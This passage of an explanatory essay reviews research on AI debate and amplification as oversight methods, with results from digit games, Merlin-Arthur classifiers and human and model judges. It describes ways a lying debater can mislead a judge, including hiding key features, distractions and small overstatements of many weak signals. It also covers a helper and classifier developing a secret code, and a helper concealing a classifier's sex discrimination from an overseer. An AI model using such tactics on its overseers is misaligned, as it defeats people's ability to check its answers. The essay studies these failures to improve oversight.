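The second problem is that a step that works in a debate may fail when nobody is arguing against it. If the animal were a German shepherd, an honest opponent would point out that some dogs have pointed ears, and would move on to the muzzle. In a debate, "pointed ears, therefore cat" only has to withstand the objections that apply to this picture. An amplified system needs rules that work for all pictures and cover every exception. Wei Dai doubted that people could write such rules down.

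Irving and colleagues describe the same gap in general terms. To compare amplification with debate, they split amplification into three modules: one answers questions, one breaks them into subquestions, and one checks the combined result. The module that generates subquestions learns by imitating people, so it is limited to subquestions a person would think of. Debate doesn't have this limit because the opponent looks for the weak point. They suggest training the questioner as an adversary, which would remove the difference.

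For images, that adversary would be a model that sees the whole picture. Amplification allows this, since only the overseer has to work from pieces. Christiano's games are therefore some evidence that an overseer could check a model's account of a cat picture by looking at individual pixels, but much weaker evidence that workers who see only pixels could produce the account themselves.

### Conclusions that rest on many weak signals

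The faint signs of cancer that radiologists detect in a patch of normal-looking breast tissue are weak evidence, unlike an ear. Irving and colleagues worry about such cases because a debater is supposed to win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, but if a conclusion rests on 36 weak signals, refuting one barely weakens it. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

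They also suggest debating a total by narrowing the dispute to one item, as Alice and Bob did with the forged records, and say this works perfectly if the evidence combines by a simple operation such as addition. Suppose Alice claims the log-likelihood ratios of the 36 squares in Parikh's kind of photograph add up to +3 in favour of a gym, and Bob says they add up to −1. Halving the disputed set six times leaves one square. Alice says the rubber matting in it adds 0.3, and Bob says it adds 0.1.

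Looking at the square will not help the judge, because its value depends on how often matting appears in gyms and in kitchens. A liar can also overstate each of the 36 squares by only 0.1. This adds 3.6 to the total and multiplies the odds of a gym by about 37, yet each dispute is only over whether a square is worth 0.3 or 0.4. The honest player needs a large set of labelled photographs to settle even one of these disputes.

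### How much the judge has to see

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out when the true answer wins in a simplified version of the digit game. The world is a list of features, such as pixels, and the correct answer is the value of some function of them. Each debater answers with a number and then reveals N features, which they cannot falsify. The judge starts with the right probabilities for every possible world and updates on the revealed features to reach an estimate. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins.

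If the answer depends on at most N features, the judge reaches the right conclusion, because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the judge's conclusion can be as wrong as possible.

Kovařík and Carey describe several kinds of question on which debate can fail. Suppose the answer is yes only if ten features all have the value 1, and each feature is equally likely to be 1 or 0. If all ten are 1 and the honest debater can show three, the liar uses his turns on irrelevant features. With seven features still unseen, the judge puts the chance of a yes at 1 in 128. If the question is whether the number of 1s is odd, as with the 36 random squares earlier, a liar can win by keeping one feature hidden. The question about matching squares has the same problem. If each debater may reveal one pixel, the liar reveals an irrelevant one, and the judge never sees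 both squares.

The third kind involves distractions. A liar reveals something that looks damaging, such as a bright pixel that might be a whisker, and the honest debater has to use one or more turns explaining it. With enough distractions, the debate ends before the honest debater gets to the main point.

The judge can also be misled when the evidence for the right answer is spread over many weak squares. Suppose that in a photograph of a gym, 30 squares each add 0.3 to the log-odds that it shows a gym rather than a kitchen, three misleading squares each subtract 2, and three add nothing. The total is +3, or odds of about 20 to 1 for a gym. If each debater reveals three squares, the judge sees +0.9 from one and −6 from the other, and concludes that the odds are about 160 to 1 for a kitchen.

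A careful judge could notice that the verdict is unreliable. In this model, debaters do best to reveal their strongest evidence first, so no unseen square can favour a gym by more than 0.3. But the 30 remaining squares could together add as much as 9, more than enough to reverse the result. The judge still can't tell which answer is right.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest a test for debates whose answers nobody knows. If the result depends heavily on who speaks first, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. In the digit game with six pixels and no precommitment, the honest player won 67.4% of the time when moving first and 81.5% when moving second. With precommitment the figures were 87.4% and 90.4%, so the test correctly identifies the version with precommitment as the better one. Part of the gap between moving first and second may come from imperfect play, since in Kovařík's repetition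 of the experiment the second player's advantage mostly disappeared as the search got stronger.

These debaters can only reveal features. They cannot make claims, such as "this brown patch is a dog's ear", that they then have to stand by. Kovařík and Carey consider such claims critical to the success of debate, because each one limits what a liar can say next. Claims also remove several of the difficulties. An honest debater who can only reveal features has to show the entire fire lane to defend "the fire lane is empty", but if debaters can make claims, the opponent has to say where the vehicle is, and the judge looks there. For the matching squares, the honest debater says that both are black, and the opponent has to say which one is white.

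A judge can even use claims to settle whether a figure is in one piece, which no vote on small fragments can do. Bob says that it is in two pieces and names a point in each. Alice says that a line of at most 1,000 black pixels joins the two points, and names its midpoint. Bob says which half has a gap, and Alice names the midpoint of that half. After ten rounds, they are down to neighbouring pixels, and the judge looks at the one that Bob calls white. If the figure is in one piece, Alice can name true midpoints every time, and the judge will see a black pixel. If it is in two, at least one half of every line she proposes has a gap, so Bob can choose a half with a gap every time, and the judge will see a white pixel.

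### A secret code between player and judge

Irving and colleagues trained their judge before the game because training it together with the players would have given it the right answers. Training them together also risks letting them develop a code. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, describe a classifier that has to tell pictures of boats from pictures of islands after a helper shows it one part of each picture. Both kinds contain sea and sky, so the helper can learn to show sea if the picture has a boat and sky if it has an island, and the classifier can learn what each one means. It would then be right every time, although a patch of sea by itself doesn't show whether there is a boat.

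Their remedy adds a second sender, Morgana. Merlin tries to show the classifier, Arthur, a piece of the image that leads to the right class, while Morgana tries to show him one that leads to the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know who sent the piece, and he may answer "don't know". If he had learned the code, in which sky stands for the other class, Morgana could fool him by showing him the sky in a picture of a boat. He therefore learns to ignore sea and sky, and Merlin has to send pieces that distinguish the two classes. Unlike debaters, Merlin and Morgana never answer each other.

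Researchers can measure how well this works on test pictures. Completeness is how often Arthur is right when Merlin sends the piece. Soundness is how often Morgana fails to make him name the wrong class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that high values of both guarantee a high average precision, the chance that another picture containing the same piece belongs to the same class. If the two classes are equally common and Morgana searches as well as Merlin does, then

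precision ≥ 1 − c − κs / (1 − c + κs)

where c is the share of pictures on which Merlin fails, s is the share on which Morgana succeeds, and κ measures how unevenly the two classes spread the same pieces over their pictures.

The example for κ has seven pictures in each class and a κ of 6. In the first class, six pictures each show a different fish, and the seventh shows six kinds of fruit. In the second class, six pictures each show one of those fruits, and the seventh shows all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur is right on 12 of the 14 pictures. But every fish appears once in each class, so a person who sees only one fish can't tell which class the picture belongs to.

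If c and s are both 5%, the formula guarantees a precision of 90% when κ is 1, 71% when κ is 6 and only 11% when κ is 100. Nobody knows κ for a realistic collection of pictures. Wäldchen and colleagues show that it cannot exceed the number of different pieces a picture contains, but that number is enormous if a piece can be any set of pixels. They assume that κ is small in practice, and suspect that Merlin would find it hard to exploit a large κ.

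The tests used pairs of MNIST digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. The measured precision was always above the guaranteed value, which supports the assumption for those digits. The guarantee was close to the measured precision when Merlin could send many pixels. When he could send very few, as a low-bandwidth overseer would need, the guarantee dropped sharply, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits.

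The method also exposed hidden sex discrimination in a test on personal records. The researchers trained Arthur to hire only men, let Merlin show him one item from each record, and penalised Merlin for showing the person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin hid the discrimination by showing education for men and working hours for women. When Arthur also had to resist Morgana, Merlin went back to showing the person's sex. With a larger penalty, Merlin kept hiding it, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, so he could no longer reliably pick out the men.

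*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) scales the method up by having the helpers select concepts that a program has extracted from the picture, instead of pixels. The guarantees it inherits are for two classes, and a large κ can still let Merlin succeed with uninformative pieces. Using concepts also creates a problem for an overseer, because a concept such as "contains a fish" is, unlike a pixel, another program's interpretation of the picture, and Arthur has no way to check it.

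### Judges who see nothing at all

Debaters can also describe a picture to a judge who cannot see any of it. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) used four small vision-language models as debaters and a larger text-only model as the judge. The questions ranged from yes-or-no questions about what a picture shows to college-level problems with diagrams. Two models debated only when their answers differed, so neither had to argue for an answer other than its own. The judge received both models' descriptions of the picture and two rounds of arguments.

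The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which one model argues for its answer and the judge questions it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions where two models disagreed. The last two columns show the judge's accuracy in each model's sessions.

| Model | Its own answer | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 |
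| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 |

The large gains for the weaker models mostly show that their opponents were often right. A fairer comparison is with always accepting the answer of Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest of the four, which gives 55.0% in its debates, while the judge got 60.5%. Nearly half of all the debates were about yes-or-no questions, where a coin toss between two disagreeing models would be right half the time, so the judge did only a little better than chance. When one debater was far better than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on the yes-or-no questions, the judge's answers got worse.

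Irving and colleagues had thought debate useless if the judge never sees the coin, but this judge learned something anyway. It was told to score each argument for relevance, plausibility and detail, and to check whether the argument agreed with the same debater's description of the picture. A liar can therefore lose by contradicting himself, without anyone checking the picture. It may also have helped that the judge was a strong reasoner and could sometimes solve a diagram problem from a description of the diagram.

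A debater who describes a picture falsely but consistently would pass all these checks. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead the judge this way, and suggest giving the judge partial access to the image. The judge in the cat-or-dog game gets such access by seeing a single pixel, which takes very little work. In consultancy, without an opponent, three of the four models convinced the judge far more often than they were right, whereas in debate the models' success rates roughly matched their accuracy.

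### People as judges

The judges in the digit and blind-judge experiments were networks, but an overseer would ideally be a person. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested both AI models and people as judges, with 507 human participants, but used no images. Each judge chose between two statements about one of ten scientific or technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life or supersonic aircraft. They chose once before and once after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

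People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before debate to 57.6% after. Consultancy did not help, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Accuracy before debate was below 50% partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final 57.6% a margin of error of about ten points. The study is decent evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs, but it does not clearly show that people judge better than chance afterwards.

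The results for model judges were mixed. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. The most capable judges had little room to improve, since they already knew most of the answers. No such knowledge is available about a photograph that the judge has never seen.

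That difference makes it hard to apply these results to images. The debaters in this study were more capable than the judge but had no private information. Carro and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with text, debate helped more than consultancy if the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. Without such an advantage, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. Debates about images are like the first case, because the debaters see the whole image and the judge doesn't. They also allow a check that the October study lacked. Revealing a pixel settles a dispute over it, but the debaters in that study could only argue about mirror life.

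Carro and colleagues also combined several judges. Independent votes, weighted by each person's confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study. Discussing the question after the debate added nothing. When three copies of the same model discussed a case, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. The pattern was reversed in groups of different models.
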